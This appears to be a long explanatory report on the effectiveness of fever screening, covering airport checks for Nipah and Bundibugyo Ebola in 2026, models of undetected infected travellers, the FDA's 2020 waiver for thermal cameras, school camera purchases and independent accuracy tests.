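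For delay, the evidence is a comparison of countries in 2009. Cowling and colleagues looked at 35 countries and found that those with entry screening reported local H1N1 transmission about 7 to 12 days later than those without. A week can be valuable to a hospital preparing for an epidemic. But catching cases at the airport cannot account for a delay that long. If infections abroad double every three days, and screening catches a share *c* of infected arrivals, it postpones the point at which a given number have got through by

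delay = 3 × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*)) days.

Catching 7% of infected arrivals, as Narita did, gives a delay of about seven hours. A seven-day delay would require catching 80%. So if the difference was real, it came from something else, such as deterrence, other measures those countries took, or differences in how hard each country looked for cases. Mouchtouri and colleagues also note that the comparison could not separate screening from those other measures.

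Reassurance is the benefit of screening best supported by evidence from the Ebola outbreak. In August 2014 airlines were cancelling flights to the affected countries, which delayed medical supplies, protective equipment and food. The few airlines that kept flying insisted on exit screening, so it helped to keep aid moving, whether or not it ever detected a patient. Even so, 58 of 187 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions against WHO advice. Reassurance can also do harm when screening is weak, because people who believe that the airport has stopped sick travellers may take fewer precautions. Several of the studies that Mouchtouri and colleagues reviewed also report that screening took money and staff from more effective measures.

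### What the reviews concluded

Health agencies reviewed this evidence again during COVID-19 and reached much the same conclusion. HIQA, Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority, examined 11 primary studies and four earlier reviews, all on airports and other points of entry. It concluded that mass thermal screening was ineffective at identifying infectious people and limiting spread, that detection rates were consistently low, and that the programmes were expensive. HIQA was uncertain whether these findings applied to places such as schools. Public Health England searched for newer studies in April 2020, checked 639 records and found none that met its criteria. It called for evaluations of programmes already running.

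Australia's National COVID-19 Health and Research Advisory Committee reported in *Thermal scanning* (2020) that it had found nothing published since May of that year to challenge two earlier reviews for Australian governments. Those reviews had concluded that thermal screening would not reliably detect COVID-19 and that its benefits were unlikely to outweigh its limitations. The committee allowed that scanners might deter unwell people from going out or remind the public of the pandemic, but noted that there was no strong evidence for these effects, that there might be better ways to achieve them, and that screening could also create a false sense of security.

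These agencies do not independently confirm each other's findings. Public Health England was updating a review by ECRI, an American research institute, and NCHRAC also relied on the ECRI review. ECRI drew largely on Mouchtouri and colleagues' review and on simulations, including the one by Quilty and colleagues. Nearly all of this evidence concerns detection, and hardly anyone had measured the effect on spread. The reviews therefore have strong evidence that scanners find few cases, but weaker evidence that scanners do not reduce spread.

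Drawing on earlier outbreaks, Australia's committee of chief health officers agreed in May 2013 not to deploy thermal scanners in a pandemic. Its advisers said scanners suit only illnesses that have a short incubation period and give a large share of infected travellers a high fever. Of the diseases airports had screened for, dengue came closest to meeting the fever criterion. Ebola symptoms can take three weeks to appear, yet airports checked temperatures for it again in 2026, and for Nipah virus as well.

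## Airport checks for Nipah and Ebola in 2026

### Nipah, January

In late January 2026, India announced two confirmed cases of Nipah virus in West Bengal. Nipah spreads mainly through food that infected bats have contaminated. It can kill up to 75% of patients but does not pass easily between people. Within days, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Pakistan were checking temperatures at airports, and Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam had tightened screening, according to Arab News' *WHO does not recommend airport screening for Nipah* (2026). The health ministries described the checks as a precaution.

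On 30 January the WHO said that it did not recommend airport screening and that the risk of spread was low. Neither patient had travelled with symptoms, and none of their more than 190 contacts had tested positive or fallen ill, so almost any fever the scanners found would have had another cause. Piero Olliaro, a professor of poverty-related disease at Oxford, said the checks were likely to be ineffective because the disease is so rare, and that countries sometimes run them to be seen "flexing the muscles". He and other experts said that each false alarm leads to slow follow-up testing, and wanted the effort to go into vaccines and into tracking the virus where it was spreading. The ministries described the checks as a precaution. That would justify a cheap check that might work, but it is not evidence that a thermometer could find Nipah.

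### Ebola: the American and European responses

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or specific treatment. Two days later the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, a formal alert under the International Health Regulations. By 2 December the DRC had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), making this the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

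The United States restricted entry within three days. From 18 May it refused entry to foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, Ebola's maximum incubation period. Returning citizens and permanent residents had to land at Washington Dulles, and the Miami Herald reported that the government added Atlanta and Houston within a week. CDC's *Enhanced Ebola Airport Screening Begins at Washington-Dulles International Airport* (2026) describes the procedure. Staff take the travellers to a separate area, ask about their journey and symptoms, look for signs of illness and take their temperature with a non-contact thermometer. A public health officer evaluates anyone with a fever or other symptoms. Everyone else continues their journey, and the CDC passes their contact details to the local health department.

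The government then extended the entry ban to permanent residents. By 17 August, airlines could not board US-bound passengers, including US citizens, who had been in the DRC within the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *2026 Ebola Traveler Escalation and Resolution Network (TERN) Reference Sheet* (2026). Since 3 November, passengers on every international flight to the United States have had to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC, according to CDC's outbreak summary (2026).

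Airport screening continued mainly for US citizens coming from Uganda and South Sudan. Uganda confirmed its last case in June, and the CDC included South Sudan because it borders the DRC. The CDC's *Interim Guidance for Public Health Assessment and Management of Travelers* (2026), updated on 28 October, asks health departments to contact these travellers soon after arrival and makes later check-ins optional. It says the few people who reach the US from the DRC should stay at home and receive two visits a day for 21 days. As of 28 October, the CDC had no recommendations for travellers from Kenya or Nigeria, which had both reported imported cases that month.

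The CDC's *Partner Situational Awareness Report* (2026) of 11 June put the number of passengers screened at over 3,300, and the CDC's 23 June report put it at 4,108. The rate had fallen from about 160 a day to fewer than 70. The CDC's November summary gives no newer total but reports no confirmed US cases of Ebola from this outbreak.

The lack of cases is almost no evidence of how well the screening worked. In June the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's public health agency, estimated that about one in 23,000 travellers from the two worst-affected provinces would be infected (90% uncertainty interval one in 13,000 to one in 54,000; *Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA*, 2026). At that rate, 4,108 passengers would include an average of 0.18 infected people, and there would be about an 84% chance that none were infected. Most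 of the passengers probably came from places with less Ebola, which would make zero infections even more likely.

ECDC also warned about false alarms, since early Ebola symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses. In the pooled accuracy studies, handheld thermometers wrongly flagged 8% of people without a fever. At that rate, screening 23,000 travellers, one of them infected, would produce about 1,840 false alarms, and the thermometer might still miss the infected person.

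*Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (Dunning, Binetti and colleagues, 2026) compares policies in June 2026 with those during the West African epidemic and finds that European countries mostly stopped screening arrivals.

| Country | At the border, 2013–16 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening at designated airports | Entry bans, screening at designated airports, monitoring for 21 days |
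| United Kingdom | Screening at major airports and on Eurostar | No routine screening; returning aid and health workers register and report |
| Belgium | Passenger locator forms and airport screening | No routine screening; health workers register through their employers |
| France | Airport questionnaires and screening | No routine screening; travellers monitor themselves |
| Germany | Questionnaires at major airports | No routine screening; authorities urge returning health workers to report |
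| Italy | Variable airport screening and questionnaires | No routine screening; returning travellers must report to health authorities |
| Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | No routine screening | No routine screening |

Europeans returning from an area affected by Ebola watch for symptoms for 21 days and call a doctor if any appear. Only people with a high-risk exposure go into quarantine. This approach suits Ebola because infected people, unlike those with influenza or COVID-19, are not thought to pass the virus on before they have symptoms. Missing an infected traveller at the airport therefore does little harm if the traveller reports symptoms promptly.

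*An imported case of Bundibugyo virus infection, France, June 2026* (Mailhe, Pannetier and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care doctor who had spent five weeks at an Ebola treatment centre. He felt exhausted on 19 June and flew from Bunia to Kinshasa that day. Screeners at both airports found no fever. On the overnight flight to Paris on 22 June he had nausea, dizziness and headaches, and took paracetamol. On landing he kept away from other passengers, walked to the airport medical centre and told the staff where he had been. He never had a fever, even in hospital, so a thermal camera in Paris would not have flagged him. By early August none of his five identified contacts had developed symptoms. But he was an Ebola specialist who knew to report his symptoms, and other travellers may be slower to recognise or report theirs.

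The American and European policies reflect similar doubts about screening. In May the CDC said it wanted wider powers to suspend entry partly because cases are hard to identify at the country's many ports of entry. The policies differ on whether to ban travellers from the outbreak area or trust them to report symptoms. Up to mid-November, the United States had no imported cases under the ban and Europe had one, which infected nobody else. That difference is too small to show which policy works better. The ban could also discourage Americans from volunteering near the outbreak, because aid workers must spend 21 days in a third country before flying home. Dunning and colleagues raise the same concern about the waiting periods that the DRC imposed on people leaving affected areas.

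### The June forecast

Quilty, who led the 2020 COVID-19 simulation, adapted it to Bundibugyo virus and released the code as *airport_screening_ebola_bvd* (2026). The resulting paper, *Estimating the effectiveness of syndromic screening at airports for Bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (2026), estimates that 65% of infected travellers would arrive undetected with checks at both ends of a 12-hour flight (95% credible interval 38% to 76%). The figure for COVID-19 was 46%.

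A calculation with averages, for 100 infected travellers, shows where the 65% comes from:

1. An infected person feels well for about 7.7 days, then has symptoms for about four days before becoming too ill to fly. That leaves 11.7 days on which they could board. If every day is equally likely, 34 of the 100 have symptoms at departure and 66 do not.
2. The exit check catches 86% of people with symptoms, or 29 of the 34. Five slip through.
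3. About four of the other 66 develop symptoms during the flight.
4. The entry check catches 86% of these nine, or about eight.

About 63 of the 100 get through. The small difference from 65 probably arises because the simulation varies the length of each stage from person to person.

The time a patient can travel while ill matters most. The COVID-19 simulation assumed 9.1 days, compared with four days here. A disease that quickly confines people to bed therefore leaves fewer ill travellers for a scanner to detect. Fewer infected people fly, but a larger share of those who do still feel well.

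The 86% is a generous assumption. Mailhe and colleagues cite a study in which about 75% of Bundibugyo patients had a fever, and they think even this is too high, because doctors use fever as one of the criteria for testing. If the checks detect only fever, and catch 86% of people with one, the number who get through rises from 63 to 72. Questions about other symptoms could catch some of these people, if they answer honestly.

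The credible interval is wide because the inputs come from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012. No patient-level data from the 2026 outbreak were available in June. At the favourable end of the interval, screening would catch 62% of infected travellers. In the calculation above, that would require people to stay well enough to fly for about 12 days after falling ill.

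A growing outbreak makes screening worse, because more people caught the virus this week than last week. At any moment, recently infected people, who still feel well, outnumber those infected long enough ago to be ill. If *r* is the growth rate per day (0.693 divided by the doubling time in days), the share of infected people able to fly who have symptoms is

(e^(−7.7*r*) − e^(−11.7*r*)) / (1 − e^(−11.7*r*)).

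| Doubling time of the outbreak | Share with symptoms at departure | Share caught by the exit check |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 34% | 29% |
| 43 days | 32% | 28% |
| 14 days | 28% | 24% |
| 7 days | 22% | 19% |

Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 1,048 on 21 June to 11,613 on 17 November, an average doubling time of about 43 days, so growth reduced screening's effectiveness only slightly over that period. The reduction is largest in the first weeks of a fast outbreak, when governments are usually setting up their checks.

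A second preprint from June, *Limitations of cross-border containment strategies for Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion with a different model and extends it to laboratory tests. It concludes that both symptom checks and molecular tests such as PCR would miss most infected travellers. Molecular tests can detect infections earlier than symptom checks, as Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental limits to the effectiveness of traveler screening with molecular tests*, but a recently infected person may have too little virus to detect. The French doctor had been ill for four days when the hospital tested his blood. One commercial PCR kit was positive and another was negative, and the national reference laboratory confirmed the infection later that night.

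The first preprint recommends controlling the outbreak at its source and strengthening clinical surveillance in countries that receive many travellers from affected areas. The second recommends quarantine and monitoring after arrival, for long enough to cover the longest incubation periods. Since people do not transmit Ebola before they have symptoms, quarantine adds to monitoring mainly when travellers ignore or hide their symptoms. The case for quarantine therefore depends on how honestly and quickly travellers report symptoms, which neither abstract quantifies.

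### The October cases

Kenya had prepared for months. *Kenya prepared for Ebola. It still slipped through* (Princewill, 2026) reports that the country had trained nearly 5,000 health workers. allAfrica's *Kenya Races to Trace Contacts After First Ebola Death* (2026) reports more than 650,000 travellers screened and 267 samples tested. On 6 October the health minister announced the country's first case, a Kenyan man who had lived in the DRC for seven years. He had fallen ill about a month earlier and sought treatment at several health facilities there, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Confirms First Ebola Case as Patient Returns From DRC* (2026). On 2 October he went by road from Beni to Kampala, and the next day he flew to Nairobi, where he died.

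Xinhua's *Uganda tightens Ebola screening after 2 patients transit* (2026) reports that, according to Uganda's health ministry, an Ebola patient passed thermal screening because he had taken paracetamol to suppress his fever. Someone on his route should have been checked on entering Uganda, on leaving it and on landing in Nairobi. If all three checks rely on temperature, the same tablets can defeat them all.

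His history was more informative than his temperature. Kenya put more weight on travel history the day after the announcement, when it sent all arrivals from ten African countries, including Uganda, through one gate at Nairobi's main airport for screening, according to allAfrica's *Arrivals From 10 African Countries Face Enhanced Ebola Screening* (2026). This narrows whom to check, but a temperature check at the gate would still clear a man taking paracetamol. Contact tracing did better. By 23 October Kenya had nine confirmed cases, and the other eight were relatives or health workers already in quarantine when diagnosed.

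Nigeria reported its first case on 20 October. That patient had also travelled from the DRC through Uganda but had no symptoms while travelling, so no symptom check could have detected the infection.

These two cases illustrate the two ways a fever check can fail. The failure rate can't be calculated from them, because that requires the number of infected people who tried to travel, including anyone the checks stopped. An infected traveller turned back at Kinshasa would appear in the DRC's case count as one patient among thousands, whereas one who reaches Abuja makes international news, so the usual bias towards counting catches is reversed. Even if these two were the only infected people who tried to fly, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would extend up to 84%.

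The cases cast some doubt on the model's 86%. In the calculation above, at most about five of every 67 infected travellers who get through have symptoms by the time they land, even if the second check misses every traveller with symptoms whom the first check missed. Of the three patients known to have carried the virus by air to France, Kenya and Nigeria undiagnosed, two had symptoms when they flew. At a rate of five in 67, two or more out of three would have symptoms only about 2% of the time. Three cases is a small sample, and the Kenyan's long illness is puzzling because, under the model, patients should be too sick to fly after about four days. His first symptoms may have had another cause. Even so, real checks probably catch well under 86% of travellers with symptoms.

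### Uganda's response and the case for exit screening

Both October patients had passed through Entebbe, Uganda's main airport. The health ministry installed more temperature scanners there, and its permanent secretary, Diana Atwine, made an unannounced inspection on 21 October. She acknowledged that scanners could miss cases because some patients have normal temperatures or take medicine. Judging by the ministry's account of the two patients, more scanners would not have detected either.

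Atwine also announced plans for special courts to prosecute travellers who knowingly conceal symptoms. That addresses the Kenyan case more directly, but it could keep sick people at home or encourage them to hide a fever. *Airport screening misses half of disease cases but could be improved*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that at best 25% of people honestly disclosed exposure to influenza during the 2009 pandemic. The new American travel statement also relies on travellers to be honest.

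In June, Jean Kaseya, director general of the African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, wrote to health ministers asking every member state to strengthen checks on departing travellers, according to the agency's public summary of the letter (Africa CDC, 2026). Checks at the source need to cover only a few airports, while entry checks must cover every destination. Africa CDC also stressed confidence, calling exit screening "practical, visible and verifiable". It said that such measures would make broad travel restrictions unnecessary, which would protect trade and the movement of aid.

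Exit screening helped keep a few airlines flying to West Africa in 2014, which gives the confidence argument some support. But the United States widened its restrictions between June and November 2026 despite exit screening. European governments avoided general travel bans, but Dunning and colleagues attribute this to WHO and ECDC guidance on proportionate measures and do not mention exit checks as a reason. In the June model, which already includes an exit check, 65% still get through undetected.

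### What the 2026 programmes record

Uganda's Ebola screening system collects more than the counts most earlier programmes kept. According to WHO's *Screening at Uganda's points of entry and exit strengthens Ebola outbreak response* (2026), screening began on 16 May and grew to 38 sites. Staff record each arriving traveller's temperature, and the traveller fills in an electronic form with personal details, travel history and symptoms. If someone later tests positive, officials can look up their temperature reading and form. They can also calculate how often each site flags people and notice a thermometer that never reads high.

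In the United States, the CDC's assessments and travellers' contact details go into a data platform that local health departments can open, and the CDC asks departments to track how well they monitor arrivals. Departments follow travellers for 21 days, as they did in 2014. Few Ebola infections stay hidden that long, so this follow-up is the closest any border programme comes to checking whether the travellers it cleared were infected. The check is weaker than in 2014 for travellers from Uganda and South Sudan, because their check-in is optional.

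Neither system's published description covers medicines, although fever reducers confused the results at Narita in 2009 and played a part in the Kenyan case. Asking about them would take seconds, but a traveller trying to hide a fever would probably lie. The four assessments of Uganda's screening in May and June examined procedures and readiness, and the WHO's account includes no estimate of the share of infected travellers detected. Officials could begin with the two October patients, whose temperatures and declarations should be on file if the system was still running when they crossed Uganda.

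## Fever cameras sold under a US regulatory waiver

In 2020 fever screening spread from airports to schools, offices and shops. That April, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped enforcing its rule that manufacturers get clearance before selling thermal cameras for measuring body temperature. Within a year more than 200 companies were making or advertising such devices, many with no experience of thermal imaging or medical equipment, according to *Temperature scanners being used to check for covid can be wildly inaccurate*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Independent.

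### How a camera estimates body temperature

A fever camera gets from a face to an alarm in four steps:

1. The sensor picks up infrared radiation from the skin, and software converts it into a skin temperature.
2. The software corrects for drift in the sensor using a blackbody, a heat source of precisely known temperature in the camera's view. If the blackbody is at 35.0°C and the camera reads 35.4°C, the software subtracts 0.4°C from every reading.
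3. A formula converts skin temperature into an estimate of the temperature in the mouth or the body's core. The simplest formula adds a fixed amount.
4. The software compares the estimate with a cut-off, such as 38°C, and sounds an alarm if it is higher.

Fever cameras can work well in good conditions. *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a study led by FDA scientists, covered more than 1,000 people at a university health centre in Maryland, about 11% of whom had an oral temperature above 37.5°C. Everyone waited indoors for at least 15 minutes, and the researchers used two good cameras with a blackbody. They derived the conversion formula from 60% of the people and tested it on the rest. Readings from the warmest point near the inner corner of the eye, or on the whole face, gave sensitivity and specificity between 84% and 94%.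 Readings from the centre of the forehead were less accurate. Some sessions took place in rooms as warm as 29°C, with similar results, which suggests that time to adjust to the room matters more than its exact temperature.

A busy entrance has few of these advantages. Distance reduces the number of pixels on a face, and some of the devices sold in 2020 had sensors of about 1,000 pixels, or roughly 32 by 32. If the camera's view is a metre wide where the person stands, each of those pixels covers about 3 cm of face and blends the corner of the eye with the cooler skin around it. With a sensor of 76,000 pixels, each pixel would cover about 3 mm. People in a crowd also stand at different distances, look in different directions and block each other from view. Outdoor heat and cold change skin temperature much faster than core temperature, so the conversion formula gives the wrong answer for someone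 who has just come in. According to The Daily Beast's *Schools Spent Millions on Faulty COVID Scanners*, some devices sold to schools regularly failed when a person had spent too long in the sun.

Manufacturers added software that finds faces in the image, so that the camera can take readings from several people as they move and check whether they are wearing masks. A Texas school district announced in a press release, published by the teachers' association ATPE, that its cameras would read up to 30 people at a time as they walked down a hallway. Face detection made it possible to market the cameras for crowds. It locates the area to measure, but it doesn't put more pixels on the face or give the skin time to adjust.

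### The waiver of April 2020

Before the pandemic, a manufacturer had to send the FDA a notification with evidence about its camera and wait for clearance, which took around 130 days, according to IPVM's *FDA "Does Not Intend to Object" To Unapproved Fever Detection Cameras* (2020). IPVM is a trade publication that tests surveillance equipment. On 16 April 2020 the FDA announced that, for the length of the COVID-19 emergency, it would not object to the sale of uncleared cameras for a first check of body temperature, provided they created no "undue risk". This was a decision not to enforce a rule, and so differed from a formal emergency authorisation, for which the agency reviews the product. Its conditions, in FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Telethermographic Systems* (2020), were:

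- The camera meets the international standard for fever-screening cameras, IEC 80601-2-59:2017, or performs similarly in tests. Similar performance could mean a laboratory error of at most ±0.5°C between 34°C and 39°C, a blackbody, and drift below 0.2°C.
- A second device, such as a clinical thermometer, confirms every high reading.
- The label tells users to measure one person at a time and not to rely mainly on the camera to diagnose or rule out COVID-19.
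- The label explains how distance, room temperature and airflow affect the reading, and makes clear if the FDA has not cleared the device.

These conditions were sensible, but sellers did not have to show the FDA that they met them. The document described them as recommendations, although a company that ignored them risked enforcement. The FDA also waived its rules on registering companies, listing products and reporting corrections, so sellers did not have to identify themselves to the agency.

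The technical standard covers only accuracy in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues wrote in late 2021 that there was still no agreed method for testing how accurately these cameras estimate body temperature in people.

### A purchase in Fayette County, Georgia

On 10 August 2020 the school board of Fayette County, Georgia, approved buying up to 75 thermal cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision at $7,000 each. The district bought 70 of them for $490,000 in local sales tax money and installed them in all its schools, according to IPVM's *No Blackbody Mistake, Half Million Dollar, Hikvision Fever Camera System in Georgia*. The district has 24 schools, according to The Markup's *Schools Are Buying Up Surveillance Technology to Fight COVID-19* (2020).

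The board's evidence on accuracy came from the manufacturer's specifications. Mike Sanders, the assistant superintendent, told members that the camera was accurate to half a degree Fahrenheit, but Hikvision specified that figure for a camera with a blackbody. The district had bought no blackbodies because its security contractor, Ultimate Security, did not recommend them. Without one, the specified error was ±0.9°F, equal to the FDA's limit of ±0.5°C, and IPVM typically measured errors of ±1.0°F to ±1.5°F.

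The superintendent, Jody Barrow, also mentioned video clips of the camera detecting people carrying hot water or coffee. These clips were not evidence that the camera could detect a fever, because coffee is tens of degrees hotter than skin, while a fever raises body temperature by a degree or two. The contractor's president had asked several users and four distributors about Hikvision's reputation, according to The Citizen's *Taxpayer criticizes Fayette School Board for buying facial recognition cameras*. None of the published accounts mentions a trial on people with fevers.

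Sanders told the board that students would not have to stop and that no administrator would have to stand at the door. The system would send the principal a photograph of any student with a high reading, and the principal would find the student. *Reliable readings or mixed signals?* (2020), an article in The Prowler, a student newspaper at one of the schools, reported that by October most students were walking in without pausing, usually with their heads down. If the system matched the 92.3% specificity of scanners in the pooled accuracy studies, a school with 1,000 healthy students would get about 77 false alarms every morning. None of the accounts gives the number of alarms or confirmed fevers.

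At a board meeting two weeks after the vote, a taxpayer argued that temperature guns would have been enough. In the pooled studies, handheld thermometers were about as accurate as scanners, though someone would have had to stand at each door and use them.

The district disabled the cameras over data security in the summer of 2021, about a year after buying them. Parents had raised questions at a July board meeting, after the Federal Communications Commission announced plans to ban sales of Hikvision products, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC. Some speakers in 2021 also asked why the person who recommended the system had profited from the sale, according to The Citizen's *Keep Covid face masks voluntary*. North Carolina had already stopped recommending school checks in March 2021, following updated CDC advice, according to WFAE (2021).

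Like Fayette, Baldwin County, Alabama, bought thermal cameras. It spent about $1 million on 144 of them, which the supplier said could read 30 people a second. KVIA's *Thermal cameras that read temperatures being installed in every Baldwin school* (2020) describes a demonstration in which the supplier warmed himself to 100°F with a hand warmer and the camera detected it. The face of a person with a mild fever is usually cooler than that, so the demonstration was easier than detecting a mild fever. The district had not yet decided what to do when a student arrived with a fever.

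### What independent tests found

IPVM tested seven devices that went on sale in 2020 without FDA clearance and compared them with two cleared devices. The new devices gave a reading only when their software found a face, so the researchers cut a hole in the forehead of a printed paper face and put a heat source behind it. They raised the source from 35°C to 40°C in quarter-degree steps, taking 21 readings with each device.

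The cleared devices' readings tracked the source temperature almost perfectly. All seven new devices read too high at low temperatures and too low at high ones, so their readings bunched around normal body temperature. A person with a core temperature of 38°C could get a reading of about 36.7°C. One device gave nearly the same reading at every setting.

If the software shows only half of any rise above 36.5°C, a person whose reading should be 38.5°C appears as 37.5°C and does not trigger an alarm set at 38°C. A buyer who knew about the adjustment could lower the alarm setting to compensate, but the manufacturers had not disclosed one. If a device gave everybody the same number, no alarm setting would pick out the people with fevers.

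Four of the manufacturers rejected the findings. They said their systems did not manipulate readings, although some used software to "self-calibrate" to their surroundings. The chief executive of one, ZKTeco, said that healthy employees coming in on a hot Arizona day might otherwise set off the alarm all day. Subtracting the same amount from everyone who has just come in from the heat would be a reasonable response to that problem. But pulling high readings down and low readings up also shrinks the difference between the readings of sick and healthy people. Sellers have a commercial reason to prefer devices that rarely sound an alarm, since customers notice false alarms but rarely find out about missed fevers.

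The IPVM test was limited to one unit of each model and included no human subjects. The two wall-mounted cameras distorted temperatures less than the five tablet-style kiosks. IPVM earns its income from members, largely in the security industry, though no manufacturer paid for the study.

Adams, Bucknall and Kouzani (2021), in *An initial study on the agreement of body temperatures*, tested three other commercial systems on 71 people entering a university building in Australia over five days in August 2020. Some people took part more than once, giving 107 rounds of measurement. Participants waited five minutes if they had just been outside, stood still 1.5 metres from each camera, and then used an oral thermometer.

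| | Mean reading | Standard deviation | Correlation with oral thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral thermometer | 36.37°C | 0.45°C | – |
| System 1: whole face, advertised for 30 people at once | 36.62°C | 0.34°C | 0.33 |
| System 2: corner of the eye, no blackbody | 34.47°C | 0.69°C | 0.41 |
| System 3: corner of the eye, with blackbody | 35.06°C | 0.67°C | 0.49 |

System 1's average reading was higher than the oral thermometer's, although skin is normally cooler than the mouth. Adams and colleagues suspected that a correction algorithm shifted readings towards an acceptable range. The readings also varied less than people's actual temperatures did, which suggests the same thing.

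All three systems sometimes gave the same person readings more than 0.5°C apart within 30 seconds, even though the manufacturers of two of them claimed accuracy of ±0.3°C. System 2 was accurate to within 0.1°C when the researchers pointed it at blackbodies, so most of its error probably came from the loose relationship between face and body temperature. Nobody in the study had a fever, so the researchers could not measure sensitivity. The correlations might also have been stronger in a crowd that included people with fevers, because healthy people's temperatures differ by little more than the measurement error.

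### The warning of March 2021

On 4 March 2021, shortly after the Washington Post discussed IPVM's findings with the agency, the FDA published *Improper Use of Thermal Imaging Devices*. The agency warned that thermal cameras "have not been shown to be effective or accurate" on several people at once and should not be used for mass screening. It said the cameras still generally detect a high temperature accurately when people use them properly, in a draught-free room at 20–24°C, with hats and glasses off and a thermometer to confirm high readings.

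The FDA press release named four companies that had received warning letters, and letters with the same date went to others, including *Workswell Group s.r.o* (2021). The FDA had found these claims on the companies' websites:

- *Certify Global Inc* (2021): "Thermal Reading 7 Simultaneous Reads"
- *Kogniz, Inc* (2021): "Large groups of people get screened at the same time."
- *Thermavis* (2021): "up to 6 subjects at any one time"
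- *Cantronic Systems Inc* (2021): "ideal for mass temperature screening in public transport situations"
- *Thermoteknix System Limited* (2021): "identify one or more individuals in a large crowd situation"

The FDA based these five letters on the companies' advertising and lack of clearance. It mentioned no device tests and no software that changes readings. The FDA had advised measuring one person at a time since April 2020, and IPVM pointed out the day after the waiver that sellers were already advertising crowd scanning. The warning came more than ten months later, after Fayette and Baldwin had bought their cameras.

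William Maisel, the FDA's chief medical officer for devices, told the Post that several of the systems IPVM tested "didn't have the level of accuracy that we would expect". He said the FDA had still required devices to meet performance expectations after the waiver, but the policy itself called these expectations recommendations. When IPVM asked about the Australian study, the FDA declined to comment and repeated that it expected devices to meet the IEC standard, according to IPVM's *Nature Scientific Study Of Fever Cameras Confirms Accuracy Problems And 'Correction Algorithm'*.

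Certify temporarily withdrew one of its two devices, which it had advertised as using "advanced AI technology", according to *Devicemaker pulls fever scanner off the market after FDA warning* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA closed its cases against Kogniz in August 2024 and Certify in December 2024, according to its letters *Kogniz, Inc* (2024) and *Certify Global Inc* (2024).

### Was the waiver justified?

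The FDA's defence is that thermometers were scarce and the waiver was temporary. The shortage argument is good for April 2020, when established manufacturers had long backlogs and a new company would have waited about four months for clearance. A camera could also save thermometers and staff time, even though every alarm needed a second check. In the school of 1,000 healthy students, a nurse would take 77 temperatures instead of 1,000. But the FDA also had a separate enforcement policy for clinical thermometers, which addressed the shortage more directly. And while a shortage can justify accepting a slightly worse thermometer, it doesn't justify accepting a device that reports fevers as normal.

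The argument that the waiver was temporary is weaker. A company that applied for clearance on the day of the announcement could have expected an answer by about 24 August 2020, but in the policy FDA did not ask anyone to apply. The waiver remained in force for more than three and a half years. The public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, and FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) extended the waiver for another 180 days.

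The FDA could have required more without delaying sales by much. It could have kept the registration rule, which would have given it a list of sellers, and told companies to publish the laboratory results they already needed to meet the waiver's conditions, so that a school board could check them without the agency's help. The test would have to include a face, since software that adjusts readings only after finding a face could pass a test on a bare heat source. IPVM's version of the test needed 21 readings per device, and one device that gave nearly the same reading at every setting would have missed the FDA's ±0.5°C limit by a wide margin when the source was at 39°C. The agency could also have set a deadline for clearance applications, so that the waiver ended early for companies that never applied.

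These steps would have dealt with bad cameras, but not with the problem that fever is only weakly linked to COVID-19. Britain's regulator addressed that problem in 2020 by telling businesses not to rely on temperature screening. IPVM's *Temperature Screening Is Ineffective* quotes the health minister, Lord Bethell, calling such tools products "which do not work".

The waiver ended on 7 November 2023, when the final phase of the transition began, according to the US customs notice *FDA Transition for Medical Devices Marketed Under EUA or an Enforcement Policy* (Cargo Systems Messaging Service, 2023). New fever cameras need clearance again. In April 2020, IPVM predicted that sellers would make most of their money before clearance was required again, and that buyers might have abandoned many of the cameras by then. Fayette County switched its cameras off more than two years before the waiver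 ended.

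## Two machine-learning COVID-19 detectors approved in 2021

Two COVID-19 screening tools went through official review in 2021, whereas American sellers of fever cameras did not have to show the regulator any evidence. Abu Dhabi's health department approved the EDE scanner, which guards pointed at people entering shopping malls, and the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that reads the pulse. The makers of both said machine learning could identify infected people without a fever, whom thermal cameras cannot detect.

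### How the EDE scanner was supposed to work

From 28 June 2021, guards used the EDE (Exponential Deep Examination) scanner at some malls and residential areas and at every land and air entry point in Abu Dhabi, an emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Anyone it flagged could not enter and had to take a PCR test within 24 hours, according to the government's Abu Dhabi Media Office.

The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Health Technology Review*, a two-page assessment that recommended approval, lists three components:

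1. A detector, two to five metres away, measures electromagnetic waves coming from the person.
2. A guard points an internet-connected Apple device at the person from about a metre away.
3. A machine-learning model looks in the measurement for a "spectral signature" of the virus's genetic material, RNA, and returns a positive or negative result.

*How do Abu Dhabi's EDE Covid scanners work?* (Duncan, 2021) explains that people emit electromagnetic waves, mostly infrared, which thermal cameras detect. The claim that viral RNA changes those waves enough to be detected is doubtful. S. Krishnaswamy, a retired professor at Madurai Kamaraj University in India, told The Quint in *Can EDE Scanners Detect COVID-19 Accurately?* that RNA could be detected only through the radiation it absorbs, and that the absorption would be far too small to detect at that range. Human cells also contain a great deal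 of their own RNA, which would absorb radiation in the same way. He thought the technology seemed to be a hoax. Priyanka Golellu, the other scientist The Quint consulted, also thought the method could not work.

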